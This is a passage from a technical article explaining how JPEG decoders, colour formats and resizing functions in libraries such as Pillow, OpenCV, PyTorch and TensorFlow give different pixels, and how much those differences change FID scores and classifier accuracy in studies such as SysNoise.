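| 6b or libjpeg-turbo to 7–9 | 990 | 49.0 | 0.9 |
| 7–9 to 9a–9e | 267 | 90.3 | 0.01 |
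| Accurate to floating-point transform | 997 | 55.1 | 0.45 |
| Accurate to fast transform | 998 | 46.1 | 1.3 |
| Quality 75 to quality 90 | 998 | 34.8 | 4.6 |

Nearly every image changed between the first two groups, but typically by less than one level. For the 5% of images that changed most, the PSNR was 39.6 decibels or lower, which corresponds to a typical difference of at least 2.7 levels. Beneš and colleagues note that differences below 40 decibels can become visible. The difference between 7–9 and 9a–9e is negligible by comparison. At the median PSNR, only about 12 of an image's 196,608 colour values changed, assuming each affected value moved by one level.

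The larger split comes from how the versions fill in colour. When Beneš and colleagues turned off chroma subsampling, or set all versions to copy colour values, version 6b, libjpeg-turbo and versions 7 to 9 gave identical results. Greyscale images came out the same in every version with the default transform setting. The small remaining split probably comes from colour conversion, which the developers made more accurate in version 9a.

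Neither compression quality nor image sizes that don't divide evenly into blocks changed the groups. libjpeg-turbo produced the same output on an AMD processor and an Apple M1, although it uses different instructions on each. The floating-point transform was the least consistent setting, with the 14 versions giving six different outputs.

libjpeg-turbo has been the official reference software for JPEG since 2019, but the standard also permits the output of the newer libjpeg versions. libjpeg-turbo can replace libjpeg 7 or 8 in existing programs, though its developers do not promise identical output. A system administrator who replaces the shared library could therefore change the pixels an application receives without changing the application.

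Most developers never choose a libjpeg version, because they call a larger package that has already made the choice:

- **Pillow** uses libjpeg, but Beneš and colleagues found that the version varied between systems, so identical Python code can return different pixels on two computers. Pillow-AllSIMD, a faster variant in Iglovikov's test, has a fast mode that can also change the precision of the arithmetic.
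- **OpenCV** wrote JPEG files that matched none of the versions in the 2022 study. In an earlier comparison, Dakkak, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *Frustrated with Replicating Claims of a Shared Model*, decoded one image with OpenCV and with Pillow and got different pixels along edges. They also found that libraries convert colours inconsistently even when the underlying decoding method is the same.
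- **TensorFlow** blends colour values by default, but its default transform depends on the system. A developer can request the accurate or the fast method, and TensorFlow describes the request as a hint that the software may ignore.
- **FFmpeg**, a video and image toolkit, decodes to slightly different pixels from OpenCV and Pillow. The effect on accuracy is tiny, since the three stayed within 0.04 percentage points of each other on all 13 classifiers that Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) tested in *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise*.
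- **DALI**, NVIDIA's image-loading library, can decode on the main processor or mostly on the graphics chip. The two routes fill in colour differently unless the developer switches on a setting that NVIDIA leaves off by default.

DALI can mix decoders within one dataset. On NVIDIA's Ampere GPUs, it sends 65% of the image data to a dedicated JPEG circuit by default and handles the rest elsewhere. If the GPU cannot decode an image, the CPU decodes it instead, and another setting, also off by default, enables the fast transform there. A developer who trains with DALI and wants to reproduce its pixels on another system therefore needs to know which settings and hardware were used.

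### NV12 and the loss of colour detail

Many hardware decoders output NV12, a brightness-and-colour format from video processing. *SysNoise* lists Huawei's Ascend 310 chip and Microsoft's DirectX Video Acceleration among them. NV12 stores one 8-bit brightness value for each pixel and one pair of 8-bit colour values for each 2 by 2 block of pixels. It therefore averages 12 bits per pixel, half the 24 bits of ordinary 8-bit RGB.

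NV12 achieves this saving by discarding colour detail. Suppose the left half of a 2 by 2 block is pure red, (255, 0, 0), and the right half is white. In full-range BT.601, the red pixels have Cb = 85 and Cr = 255, and the white pixels have 128 for both. NV12 stores only one Cb and Cr pair for the whole block, so a converter that averages the values stores 107 and 192. If the program that converts back copies this pair to all four pixels, the red half becomes (166, 38, 39), a much darker red, and the white half becomes (255, 217, 218), a pale pink. Blending with neighbouring blocks would give other values but could not recover the original edge. An edge between black and white would be preserved, because the two colours differ only in the brightness channel.

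A JPEG with 4:2:0 subsampling has already lost this colour detail, so a hardware decoder can store its colour values in NV12 with little further loss. The round trip loses more if a program first produces a full-colour picture and then converts it. If the conversion happens after resizing to 224 by 224 pixels, the network receives colour at an effective resolution of only 112 by 112. *SysNoise* measures the accuracy lost when each image is decoded to red, green and blue, then converted to a brightness-and-colour format and back with Huawei's software.

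### Which colour and orientation differences are errors?

Differences between decoders count as benign when they come from the choice of approved transform, the method of filling in colour or the rounding rule. Reading a full-range JPEG as video range, or applying BT.709 to a file that follows the JFIF convention, is an error because JFIF specifies which formulas to use. Reading a full-range picture as video range raises its contrast and loses detail in the darkest and brightest tones, while reading a video-range picture as full range makes it look faded.

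Some JPEG files are ambiguous about their colour format. The core JPEG standard has no field for it, so decoders rely on markers that JFIF or Adobe software adds. Without those markers, the format is "something of a guess", according to the libjpeg-turbo manual, and two programs can guess differently without necessarily breaking any rule.

Whether a program should apply an embedded colour profile depends on what the image is for. A profile defines which actual colours the red, green and blue numbers stand for. Many recent phones save photos in Display P3, which covers more vivid colours than sRGB, the usual standard for screens. The red that sRGB writes as (255, 0, 0) is about (234, 51, 35) in Display P3. A photo viewer that ignores the profile displays the wrong colours. A program that prepares images for a neural network should instead match the training pipeline. If that pipeline ignored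 profiles, as simple loading code often does, a deployed program that applies them will process images differently from training, even though its colours are more accurate.

The orientation tag records how the photographer held the camera. A program that doesn't apply it may output a sideways image, which is an error if the network's input should be upright. DALI applies the tag by default, but not every decoder does, so switching libraries can introduce this error even if the rest of the code stays the same.

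Swapping red and blue is also an error. Dakkak and colleagues say that OpenCV uses blue-green-red order for historical reasons and that Caffe and Caffe2, two early neural network libraries, adopted it. They expect the swap to most impair recognition of objects that people identify by colour, such as lemons.

### Where the differences fall in a picture

Legitimate decoders mostly disagree at boundaries between colours. Copying and blending give the same result inside an evenly coloured shirt but can differ by many levels along its outline, and the gap grows with the contrast between the colours on either side. A PSNR averaged over the whole picture therefore understates the change at the outline. Dakkak and colleagues point out that edge pixels are especially important for networks that locate objects.

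Using the wrong conversion formulas also changes flat areas. The BT.601 and BT.709 formulas give the same result for pure grey, where Cb and Cr are both 128, and differ in proportion to a colour's distance from grey. Strongly saturated colours therefore shift most, except where clipping forces both results to the same limit, 0 or 255. Confusing video range with full range changes greys as well.

Legitimate decoders do not seem to differ more on extremely dark or bright images. Beneš and colleagues repeated their tests on checkerboards and on the photos with the most pure black or pure white pixels, and found nothing unusual.

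How much of an edge difference reaches the network depends on how the image is resized. In the earlier example, copying gave the two boundary pixels Cr values of 128 and 180, and blending gave them 141 and 167. Both pairs average 154, so a resizer that averages the two pixels with equal weight removes the difference, barring clipping and rounding. A resizer that keeps only one of the two pixels preserves the full 13-level difference.

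## Why do resizing functions with the same name disagree?

Resizing discards much more of a photo than decoding does. In the dog photo, about 137 original pixels become one. Libraries offer resizing functions with names such as "bilinear" and "bicubic", but the name determines only part of the calculation. *Bilinear down/upsampling, aligning pixel grids, and that infamous GPU half pixel offset* (2021) says that "bilinear" has no agreed meaning and that even image-processing professionals get it wrong, and mentions bugs that reached production software.

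### Resizing in four steps

Shocher (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling*, divides resizing into four steps. The calculation runs backwards, from the output to the input, so that every output pixel gets a value:

1. Map each output pixel *i* to a position *x* in the input, which usually lies between two pixels.
2. Collect the input pixels around *x* that the kernel can reach.
3. Give each neighbour *m* the weight K(x − m), where K is the interpolation kernel.
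4. Multiply each neighbour's value by its weight and add up the results.

In one dimension,

output(i) = Σₘ K(x − m) · input(m)

For a picture, a program can apply the same calculation along the rows and then along the columns.

The name of a resizing function normally refers to the kernel. The bilinear kernel is a triangle:

K(t) = max(1 − |t|, 0)

A pixel at distance 0.25 gets a weight of 0.75, and a pixel at distance 1 or more gets nothing. The bicubic kernel reaches two pixels in each direction and has negative weights in its outer part, which keeps edges sharper:

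K(t) = (α + 2)|t|³ − (α + 3)|t|² + 1, for |t| ≤ 1
K(t) = α(|t|³ − 5|t|² + 8|t| − 4), for 1 < |t| < 2

The constant α is a free choice. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (Parmar, Zhang and Zhu, 2021) lists −0.5, −0.75 and −1 as common values, so two "bicubic" functions can differ even when all their other settings match. The Lanczos kernel is a smoothly shortened version of the sinc function, sin(πt)/(πt), which would be the ideal filter if it did not extend forever.

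### Where does an output pixel fall in the input?

For the first step, libraries use different grids. If the input has *N* pixels, the output has *M*, and both count from 0, the main conventions are:

half-pixel centres: x = (i + 0.5) · N/M − 0.5
aligned corners: x = i · (N − 1)/(M − 1)
corner-based: x = i · N/M

Half-pixel centres treat each pixel as a small square with its value at the centre, and line up the outer edges of the input and output images. Aligned corners place the centres of the first and last output pixels on those of the first and last input pixels. The older corner-based grid multiplies each pixel's index by the scale without correction, so only the first pixels line up.

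*Image Resizing Confusion* (2019) shows the effect by stretching the row 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 to twelve pixels with "bilinear" functions:

| Grid | Software in the 2019 test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Half-pixel centres | OpenCV | 0, 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 … 4.25, 4.75, 5 |
| Corner-based | TensorFlow 1, default | 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 … 4.5, 5, 5 |
| Aligned corners | TensorFlow 1, with an option | 0, 0.45, 0.91, 1.36 … 4.09, 4.55, 5 |

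When an image shrinks, the corner-based grid shifts the whole picture because it samples (N/M − 1)/2 input pixels further up and to the left than half-pixel centres do. For the dog photo this is about 5.4 original pixels, or nearly half a pixel in the small version. Aligned corners leave the centre of the picture in place but sample the borders about 5.4 original pixels further out, which slightly changes the scale.

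A shift this small is easy to overlook. In HackerNoon's *How Tensorflow's tf.image.resize stole 60 days of my life*, a developer describes adjusting a network's training for weeks, with each attempt taking days. The developer found the cause only after laying a shrunken picture over the original in Photoshop and seeing that the two did not line up.

The two big neural network libraries, PyTorch and TensorFlow, have since changed their defaults. PyTorch used aligned corners up to version 0.3.1, according to Debian's packaged copy of its *upsampling.py*, and has used half-pixel centres since. TensorFlow 1 used the corner-based grid. Its old function is still available to existing programs as *tf.compat.v1.image.resize_bilinear*, with both corrections switched off. The current function, *tf.image.resize*, uses half-pixel centres. In an example in its documentation that reduces five rows to three,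 the first output row is two thirds of the first input row plus one third of the second. This matches the position of 0.33 given by the half-pixel formula.

Networks often move between libraries, so the file that describes a network also has to record the grid rule. The *Resize* operation in ONNX, a common format for such files, has at least six grid rules. One of them, "pytorch_half_pixel", is the ordinary half-pixel rule except that it returns position 0 when the output is only one pixel long.

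Resizing functions can also round differently when a program asks for a scale instead of a size. Scaling six pixels by 0.47 gives 2.82 pixels, which PyTorch rounds down to two and Shocher's method rounds up to three. With three pixels, the actual scale is 0.5. Shocher shows that if the half-pixel rule still uses the requested 0.47, it shifts the centre of the image by 0.19 input pixels, and proposes a formula that keeps the input and output centres aligned. PyTorch has a setting for whether to use the requested or the actual scale.

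### Why does shrinking need a wider kernel?

The triangle kernel reaches less than one pixel in each direction. This is enough for enlarging, where every input pixel still contributes to the result. When the dog photo is shrunk by a factor of 11.7, however, the output positions lie 11.7 input pixels apart. A bilinear function with a fixed kernel uses only the four pixels around each position, so about 97% of the photo's pixels don't affect the result.

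Skipping pixels causes aliasing, the false patterns that appear when an image has finer detail than the new grid can hold. A striped shirt may turn into broad bands that are not on the real shirt, or into one solid colour. The remedy is antialiasing, which blends away the detail that is too fine before it can turn into something else. A resizer usually does this by stretching its kernel by the reduction factor *r* = N/M and dividing by the sum of the weights:

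weight of pixel m = K((x − m)/r) / Σⱼ K((x − j)/r)

For the dog photo, the stretched triangle extends 11.7 pixels in each direction, so about 550 original pixels contribute to each output pixel. Neighbouring output pixels share many of these original pixels.

If the kernel isn't stretched, the choice of kernel matters less than the different names suggest. Parmar and colleagues point out that when the reduction factor is odd, every output position falls exactly on an input pixel. For example, reducing by three with half-pixel centres gives the positions 1, 4 and 7. The usual kernels all have a weight of 1 at distance 0 and a weight of 0 at every other whole distance, so in this example unstretched "bilinear", "bicubic" and "Lanczos" functions all copy every third pixel.

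### A row of eight pixels

The following row has two white stripes on black, and each resizer has to reduce it to two pixels:

0, 255, 255, 0, 0, 255, 255, 0

| Method | Input positions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bilinear, half-pixel centres, fixed kernel | 1.5 and 5.5 | 255, 255 |
| Bilinear, half-pixel centres, stretched kernel | 1.5 and 5.5 | 137, 137 |
| Bilinear, aligned corners, fixed kernel | 0 and 7 | 0, 0 |
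| Bilinear, corner-based, fixed kernel | 0 and 4 | 0, 0 |
| Block averaging | pixels 0–3 and 4–7 | 127.5, 127.5 |

With half-pixel centres, the first output pixel falls at (0 + 0.5) · 4 − 0.5 = 1.5, halfway between two white pixels. The fixed triangle weights each by 0.5, so the result is pure white. Aligned corners place the two output pixels on the black pixels at the ends of the row, so the result is pure black. Half of the row is white, so neither result represents it well.

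The stretched triangle reaches four pixels in each direction from position 1.5. Before division, the weights of pixels 0 to 5 are 0.625, 0.875, 0.875, 0.625, 0.375 and 0.125, which add up to 3.5. The white pixels among them (1, 2 and 5) have a combined weight of 1.875, so the output is

255 · 1.875 / 3.5 = 136.6

The result is a little lighter than mid-grey because the kernel also covers two positions to the left of the row, where there are no pixels. This resizer leaves them out and divides by the sum of the remaining weights. A resizer that repeats the black edge pixel outwards would get 119.5 instead. Two antialiased "bilinear" functions can therefore also differ in how they handle borders, though this only affects the result near the edge of a picture.

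A fixed bicubic kernel with half-pixel centres overshoots because its negative outer weights fall on the black pixels, where they subtract nothing, while the two white pixels have a combined weight above 1. The result is 287 with α = −0.5 and 303 with α = −0.75. According to its documentation, PyTorch's *torch.nn.functional.interpolate* clips such values for 8-bit input but leaves decimal values as they are, so a network may receive values brighter than white.

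Even copying the nearest pixel has two versions. PyTorch's "nearest" mode reproduces a known bug in OpenCV so that old programs keep working, and would pick pixels 0 and 4 from the row, both black. The corrected mode, "nearest-exact", matches Pillow and would pick pixels 2 and 6, both white.

Stripes at exactly this spacing are a worst case. In a smooth patch of sky, where neighbouring pixels are almost equal, all of these methods produce nearly the same result. They differ mostly in fine texture such as fur, hair, grass, fabric and small print.

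### What the common libraries do now

| Function | Grid | Does the kernel stretch when shrinking? | Changes between versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow, *Image.resize* | Half-pixel | Yes, always, for bilinear, bicubic and Lanczos | None between the versions tested in 2021 and 2026 |
| OpenCV, *cv2.resize* | Half-pixel | No for bilinear, bicubic and Lanczos; the separate "area" method averages blocks | Bicubic and Lanczos kernels still fixed in version 5.0.0 |
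| PyTorch, *interpolate* | Half-pixel | Only on request | Aligned corners by default up to version 0.3.1 |
| torchvision, *Resize* | Half-pixel | Yes, by default, for bilinear and bicubic | Before version 0.17, the default depended on the type of input |
| TensorFlow 2, *tf.image.resize* | Half-pixel | Only on request; "area" always averages | Corner-based grid by default in TensorFlow 1 |

The main remaining difference is therefore antialiasing. With default settings, bilinear resizing uses a stretched kernel in Pillow and torchvision and a fixed one in OpenCV, PyTorch's *interpolate* and TensorFlow. Keras, a simpler interface to TensorFlow, also has antialiasing off by default in *tf.keras.ops.image.resize*.

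The libraries can usually be made to agree. According to PyTorch's documentation, its resizing matches Pillow's for shrinking when antialiasing is on and aligned corners are off. The "area" methods of TensorFlow and OpenCV are the same calculation, according to TensorFlow. They weight each input pixel by the share of its area that falls inside the output pixel, which is plain block averaging for whole-number factors. But OpenCV's *cv2.resize* has no option to stretch its bilinear kernel, so a team that trains with Pillow and deploys with OpenCV needs different code to get the same pixels.

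torchvision, the companion library that prepares images for PyTorch, used to disagree with itself. It accepts either a Pillow image or a tensor, which is PyTorch's name for a block of numbers. Pillow images always went through Pillow's own antialiased resizer, whereas PyTorch left antialiasing off for tensors unless the developer asked for it. A user's question on the PyTorch forum, *Unexpected Behavior in Inference Transforms of Pretrained Models*, describes the result. The user ran the official preprocessing for a ResNet-50 on one ImageNet picture twice, first as a Pillow image and then after converting it to a tensor, and got different pixels. The explanation was in a warning in the documentation, which recommended training and running a network on the same type of input.

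Version 0.17 turned antialiasing on by default for both types to make them consistent, according to PyTorch's *Resize* documentation. The change improves new projects, but an old program that resizes tensors with the default settings will produce different pixels after an upgrade. If its network was trained on aliased images, the better resizing will create a mismatch with the training data.

### How the resizer changed the scores of image generators

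Parmar and colleagues studied the effect on a widely used score for programs that generate images. The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, measures how closely a set of generated pictures resembles a set of real ones. Every picture from both sets goes through Inception V3, an older classifier, which turns it into a list of numbers called features. The score compares the averages of the features, μ and μ̂, and their covariance matrices, Σ and Σ̂, which describe how the features vary together:

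FID = ‖μ − μ̂‖² + Tr(Σ + Σ̂ − 2(ΣΣ̂)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower scores are better, and two sets with the same averages and covariances score 0. Inception V3 takes 299 by 299 pixel images, so the software has to resize everything first. The popular FID programs for PyTorch and TensorFlow did this with a fixed bilinear kernel.

The study covered Pillow 8.0.1, OpenCV 4.5.5, TensorFlow 2.0, PyTorch 1.9, MXNet 1.8 and Keras 2.6, though MXNet uses OpenCV's resizer and Keras uses TensorFlow's. As a visual test, Parmar and colleagues shrank a thin circle to an eighth of its size. Pillow produced a connected ring, while the other libraries, which use fixed kernels, broke the circle into dots.

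They then measured FID on face photographs reduced from 1,024 to 299 pixels. In the first two columns below, Pillow's bicubic function resized the reference photos and another function resized the set under test. In the last column, the same function resized both sets. The generated faces come from StyleGAN2, one of the strongest generators of the time.

| Resizer | Same real photos in both sets | Generated faces against real photos | Generated against real, same resizer for both |
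|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow bicubic | 0 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| Pillow bilinear | 0.64 | 4.03 | 2.99 |
| TensorFlow bilinear | 4.34 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| PyTorch bilinear | 4.36 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| Copying the nearest pixel | 7.43 | 10.67 | 2.68 |

Changing only the resizer gave real photographs a score of 4.36 against themselves, worse than the 2.98 that StyleGAN2's artificial faces got under consistent preprocessing. New generators at the time typically differed by less than one point on these faces, so a resizing mismatch could easily determine which one scored best. Antialiasing mattered far more than the kernel. Pillow's bilinear and bicubic functions were only 0.64 apart, while bilinear functions that don't stretch their kernel when shrinking an image were almost seven times that distance from the reference and behaved more like nearest-pixel copying.

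The pixels changed rather little. The PSNR between Pillow's bicubic output and PyTorch's bilinear output was 37.7 decibels, or a typical difference of about 3.3 levels out of 255. That is still more than three times the typical difference Beneš and colleagues measured between the two main groups of JPEG decoders, although the two studies used different pictures.

Using one resizer for both sets removes the mismatch, but the aliased functions still gave slightly better scores. On a smaller collection of painted faces the gap was large, with 65.3 for Pillow bicubic and 57.5 for PyTorch bilinear. The generator was the same, so the lower score cannot mean that its pictures were better. Parmar and colleagues conclude that antialiased resizing makes the score more sensitive to real differences between the sets. They also found that the choice of resizer could change which training stage or competing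 method scored best.

The function used to resize the training data also affects the score. Parmar and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 on faces reduced to 256 pixels, three times for each resizing function, and used the same antialiased function whenever they calculated the score. Generators trained on Pillow's bicubic output averaged 6.21, against 5.13 for PyTorch's aliased output and 4.82 for nearest-pixel copies. The researchers suspect that antialiased images are harder to imitate because they keep more of the original information.

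These results date from 2021, and the criticised default in PyTorch's *interpolate* is still in place. Unlike a classifier's accuracy, FID adds up small shifts in the same direction across thousands of images, so it can change a lot even when very few of a classifier's individual answers would.

### Why two reductions differ from one

Pictures often shrink more than once. A messaging app may reduce a photo before sending it, and the recipient's software then reduces it again for the network. One might expect two reductions to half size to give the same pixels as one reduction to a quarter, but for most resizers they do not. The row of eight pixels shows the difference:

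| Method | One step, 8 to 2 | Two steps, 8 to 4 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bilinear, half-pixel centres, fixed kernel | 255, 255 | 127.5, 127.5 |
| Bilinear, half-pixel centres, stretched kernel | 136.6, 136.6 | 135.3, 135.3 |
| Block averaging | 127.5, 127.5 | 127.5, 127.5 |

The fixed kernel skips half the pixels when it shrinks the row by four but none when it shrinks it by two, so the two-step result is completely different. The stretched kernel has a subtler problem. Away from the borders, one reduction by four combines eight pixels with the weights

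(2, 6, 10, 14, 14, 10, 6, 2) / 64

and two reductions by two combine ten pixels with the weights

(1, 3, 6, 10, 12, 12, 10, 6, 3, 1) / 64

The second set is wider and lower in the middle, so the two-step picture is blurrier.

Shocher traces this to a mismatch between resizing software and cameras. A photo already contains some blur from the lens and sensor. If this blur is bell-shaped with a variance of *v* squared pixels, zooming the same camera out by a factor of two would give a variance of 4*v* in the original pixel units, because each pixel would cover twice the width. The photo already has *v*, so the resizer should add only 3*v*. A resizer that stretches the camera's blur to twice its width adds the full 4*v*.

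For a reduction to a quarter, the right amount to add is 16*v* − *v* = 15*v*. Two correct halvings add the same amount, 3*v* + 4 · 3*v* = 15*v*, where the factor of 4 appears because pixels are twice as wide in the second step. With plain stretching, two halvings add 4*v* + 16*v* = 20*v*, but a single reduction adds 16*v*. Shocher proves more generally that no kernel that simply stretches with the reduction factor can reproduce the zoom of a physical camera. Some stretched kernels still give the same result in one step or several, including block averaging at whole-number factors and the ideal, infinitely long sinc.

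The alternative is to calculate the kernel from the camera's blur, so that resizing undoes the blur, changes the scale and applies the blur again. In tests on photos from two cameras, this method predicted zoomed-out pictures slightly better than stretching did, by 0.2 to 0.6 decibels. It needs an estimate of the camera's blur, assumes that the blur is the same across the frame, and leaves out demosaicing, tone adjustments and compression.

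### Do classifiers notice the difference?

Shocher cropped 50 photographs to 2,047 by 2,047 pixels and reduced them to 255 by 255, either directly or in two to five steps. The longest path went through 1,349, 889, 587 and 387 pixels. The programs kept decimal values throughout, so rounding between steps did not affect the results. Two small ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-18 and MobileNetV3-Small, then labelled the central part of each reduced image. With ordinary library functions, some of the top labels changed with the number of steps, while the camera-based kernels gave practically identical results on every path.

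In a follow-up run on the same 50 photos, Shocher compared the five-step path with the direct one, using three overlapping crops of each small image. As a control, Shocher also added random noise to the direct result, making the noise as large as the pixel differences between the two paths. The table gives flip rates relative to the direct result.

| Resizer | ResNet-18, five steps | ResNet-18, noise | MobileNetV3, five steps | MobileNetV3, noise |
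|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow bilinear | 16.7% | 19.6% | 16.0% | 37.6% |
| Pillow bicubic | 6.0% | 6.0% | 5.3% | 10.4% |
| Pillow Lanczos | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| OpenCV area | 20.7% | 27.8% | 27.3% | 36.0% |
| OpenCV bicubic | 28.7% | 39.3% | 38.7% | 48.9% |
| OpenCV Lanczos | 30.0% | 41.3% | 37.3% | 48.4% |
| scikit-image cubic | 34.0% | 49.6% | 44.0% | 55.1% |
| Camera-based kernels | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

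Pillow's Lanczos function was the most stable of the library functions, probably because its stretched kernel is the closest to the ideal sinc. OpenCV's Lanczos function has nearly the same name but uses a fixed kernel, and its flip rate was at least 15 times as high. Block averaging was perfectly consistent on the eight-pixel row but not here, because none of the five steps shrinks the image by a whole number. scikit-image, another Python library, had the highest flip rates even though it antialiases by smoothing the picture with a separate bell-shaped filter before every reduction. Differences in grids and border rules also affect these figures.

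The experiment tests whether the resize path changes the classifiers' answers, not whether those answers are correct. Shocher did not compare them with correct labels, so the five-step answers may have been right as often as the direct ones. The sample is also small (2% is three of 150 crops), and crops from the same photo are not independent. Random noise of the same size changed at least as many answers in every row, so the classifiers do not seem especially sensitive to the pattern that repeated resizing leaves.

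## How much accuracy is lost when preprocessing software changes?

*SysNoise*, a 2023 benchmark of mismatches between training and deployment, provides the most complete measurements of lost accuracy. Each network was trained with one pipeline, then retested with the same weights after one step was changed. On ImageNet, changing the decoder or resizer usually lowered an ordinary classifier's top-1 accuracy by less than two points. The loss was larger for very small networks and for networks trained on smooth images but tested with a crude resizer.

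### How the benchmark works

The classification part of SysNoise covers 26 networks, all trained with the default settings of DALI, NVIDIA's image-loading library. The researchers then varied three preprocessing steps:

- **Decoder:** DALI, Pillow, OpenCV or FFmpeg.
- **Resizing:** eleven methods. Pillow and OpenCV each supply bilinear, bicubic, Lanczos and nearest-pixel versions, Pillow adds two more kernels called box and Hamming, and OpenCV adds its area method.
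- **Colour:** the round trip through a brightness-and-colour format with Huawei's software.

The benchmark gives the average and largest accuracy drops across the alternatives for the decoder and for the resizer. When the researchers repeated the ResNet-18 tests several times with fixed library versions, accuracy varied by less than 0.0001 points, so random variation between runs cannot explain the drops.

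The random choice of test images matters a little more. The ImageNet validation set has 50,000 images. If a software change switched the model's predictions on 5% of them between right and wrong, the standard error of the measured drop in accuracy would be 0.10 percentage points. A drop of one point is therefore clearly real, but a drop of 0.1 points may be due to chance.

### Results on ImageNet

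The table shows eight of the 26 networks. The drops are in percentage points, with the largest drop from any resizer in brackets.

| Network | Accuracy with training pipeline | Decoder, average | Resizing, average (largest) | Colour round trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCUNet | 63.40 | 0.41 | 4.02 (9.31) | 0.20 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.96 | 1.02 | 1.01 (2.05) | 0.13 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.39 | 0.98 | 0.75 (1.69) | 0.09 |
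| MobileNetV2 | 73.12 | 1.39 | 1.48 (2.43) | 0.07 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 76.83 | 0.75 | 1.70 (3.79) | 0.15 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 83.43 | 0.29 | 0.45 (0.93) | 0.17 |
| ViT-Base | 84.63 | 0.61 | 0.43 (0.74) | 0.93 |
| Swin-Base | 83.54 | 0.11 | 0.21 (1.27) | 0.97 |

MCUNet, which is small enough for a microcontroller with 320 kilobytes of memory, was the only network to lose four points or more when the resizer changed. Within a family, larger networks generally lost less. When the decoder changed, the smallest ResNet lost 1.98 points and the largest lost 0.68. The effect of network size is harder to isolate in the EfficientNets because the larger versions also take larger input images, which need less shrinking.

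The last two rows are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and compare the patches with one another. The others are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. The colour round trip lowered accuracy by at most 0.26 points for the convolutional networks, but by 0.80 to 1.21 points for five of the six transformers. Among the plain transformers, the drop grew with size, from 0.46 points for the tiny version to 0.80 for the small and 0.93 for the base. The benchmark includes no explanation for this.

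These are net losses, and SysNoise doesn't report flip rates, so the number of changed answers is unknown.

### How much of the decoder loss comes from the decoder?

ResNet-50's average and largest accuracy drops from changing the decoder are both 0.98 points. Pillow, OpenCV and FFmpeg must therefore all have lowered its accuracy by about the same amount, and the drop comes from leaving DALI, whichever decoder replaces it. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in their 2021 study, which shares several authors with SysNoise. Across 13 classifiers, accuracy was almost the same with those three decoders and 0.7 to 2.0 points higher with DALI.

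The 2021 results suggest that most of this gap comes from resizing. Their ResNet-50 gave these scores:

| Pipeline | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| DALI | 78.14 |
| Another decoder, Pillow bilinear resizing | 77.40 |
| Another decoder, OpenCV bilinear resizing | 78.00 |

The network lost 0.74 points of accuracy with Pillow's resizer but only 0.14 with OpenCV's. Neither pipeline used DALI's decoder, so this difference suggests that the decoder was not the main cause of the loss.

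The "DALI decoder" condition also seems to have included DALI's own resizer. Four MobileNetV2 networks appear in both studies, and their 2021 scores with the DALI decoder equal the scores that SysNoise gives for the complete DALI training pipeline. A combination of DALI's decoder and Pillow's resizer would be unlikely to match all four. (The 2021 paper describes its 13 classifiers as trained with Pillow, which is hard to reconcile with their better scores under DALI.)

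The decoder and resizing columns in SysNoise overlap, so adding them would count part of the loss twice. When SysNoise applied the changes to ResNet-50 one after another, resizing added 0.71 points to the decoder's 0.98-point loss. The total, 1.69, equals the largest drop in the resizing column. This suggests that switching both decoder and resizer lowers this network's accuracy by at most about 1.7 points, and that switching the decoder alone probably lowers it by a few tenths of a point or less.

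### Finding and outlining objects

SysNoise also tests two harder tasks, using everyday scenes from the COCO dataset for object detection and street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset for segmentation. Object detectors draw a box around each object and are scored by mean average precision, which is higher when they find the right objects and place the boxes well. Segmentation networks assign a category to every pixel and are scored by mean intersection over union, which measures how well the predicted regions overlap the correct ones. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

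The next table compares three models built around a ResNet-50. Its last column adds several changes that happen after preprocessing.

| Model and dataset | Decoder, average | Resizing, average (largest) | Colour round trip | All changes combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, ImageNet | 0.98 | 0.75 (1.69) | 0.09 | 3.95 |
| Faster R-CNN detector, COCO | 0.02 | 1.12 (3.15) | 0.10 | 10.67 |
| DeepLabV3 segmentation, Cityscapes | 0.001 | 0.02 (0.04) | 0.02 | 4.51 |

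Changing the decoder had almost no effect on detection or segmentation. The researchers present this as a difference between tasks, but the training pipelines also differed. They trained the classifiers with DALI, and the detectors and segmentation networks with Pillow, whose decoder is nearly interchangeable with OpenCV's and FFmpeg's. The table is therefore not evidence that detectors tolerate decoder changes better than classifiers do.

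Resizing mattered more for detection than for classification. The five detectors lost up to 3.15 points with the worst resizer, while the three segmentation networks lost at most 0.06.

### What the combined losses include

The combined figures are the ones most likely to be quoted, and they cover much more than preprocessing. SysNoise adds up to four other differences between training and deployment systems:

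- **Pooling:** some layers condense small groups of values into one. If the groups don't fit the grid evenly, one system drops the remainder and another adds an extra row and column.
- **Upsampling:** detectors and segmentation networks enlarge grids of values inside the network, and systems do this with different kernels.
- **Precision:** some chips store the network's numbers in 8 or 16 bits instead of 32.
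- **Box coordinates:** systems disagree about whether to add one pixel when they calculate the edge of a box.

For the ResNet-50 classifier, decoding and resizing account for 1.69 of the 3.95 accuracy points lost, so preprocessing is responsible for a little under half of the total. The change to 8-bit numbers lowered accuracy by only 0.06 points alone, but by 1.09 points on top of the other changes. Pooling and colour account for the remaining loss of about 1.2 points.

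Preprocessing accounts for a smaller share of the loss in the other two tasks, detection and segmentation. The Faster R-CNN detector lost more to steps outside preprocessing, with drops of 3.14 points from pooling alone, 2.39 from the box calculation and 1.66 from upsampling. In the segmentation network, the largest preprocessing drops add up to less than 0.1 of the 4.51 points lost. In MCUNet, by contrast, resizing alone caused a drop of 9.31 points, out of a combined loss of 9.97.

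### Why the pair of resizers matters

All these drops were measured against one training pipeline, so we can't tell from them whether the new software is worse or just different from the software used in training. To find out, Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 six times, with a different resizer each time, and tested every network with all six resizers. *SysNoise* reprints the results. Each row below shows the results for one trained network.

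| Trained with | Pillow bilinear | Pillow bicubic | OpenCV bilinear | OpenCV bicubic | Pillow nearest | OpenCV nearest |
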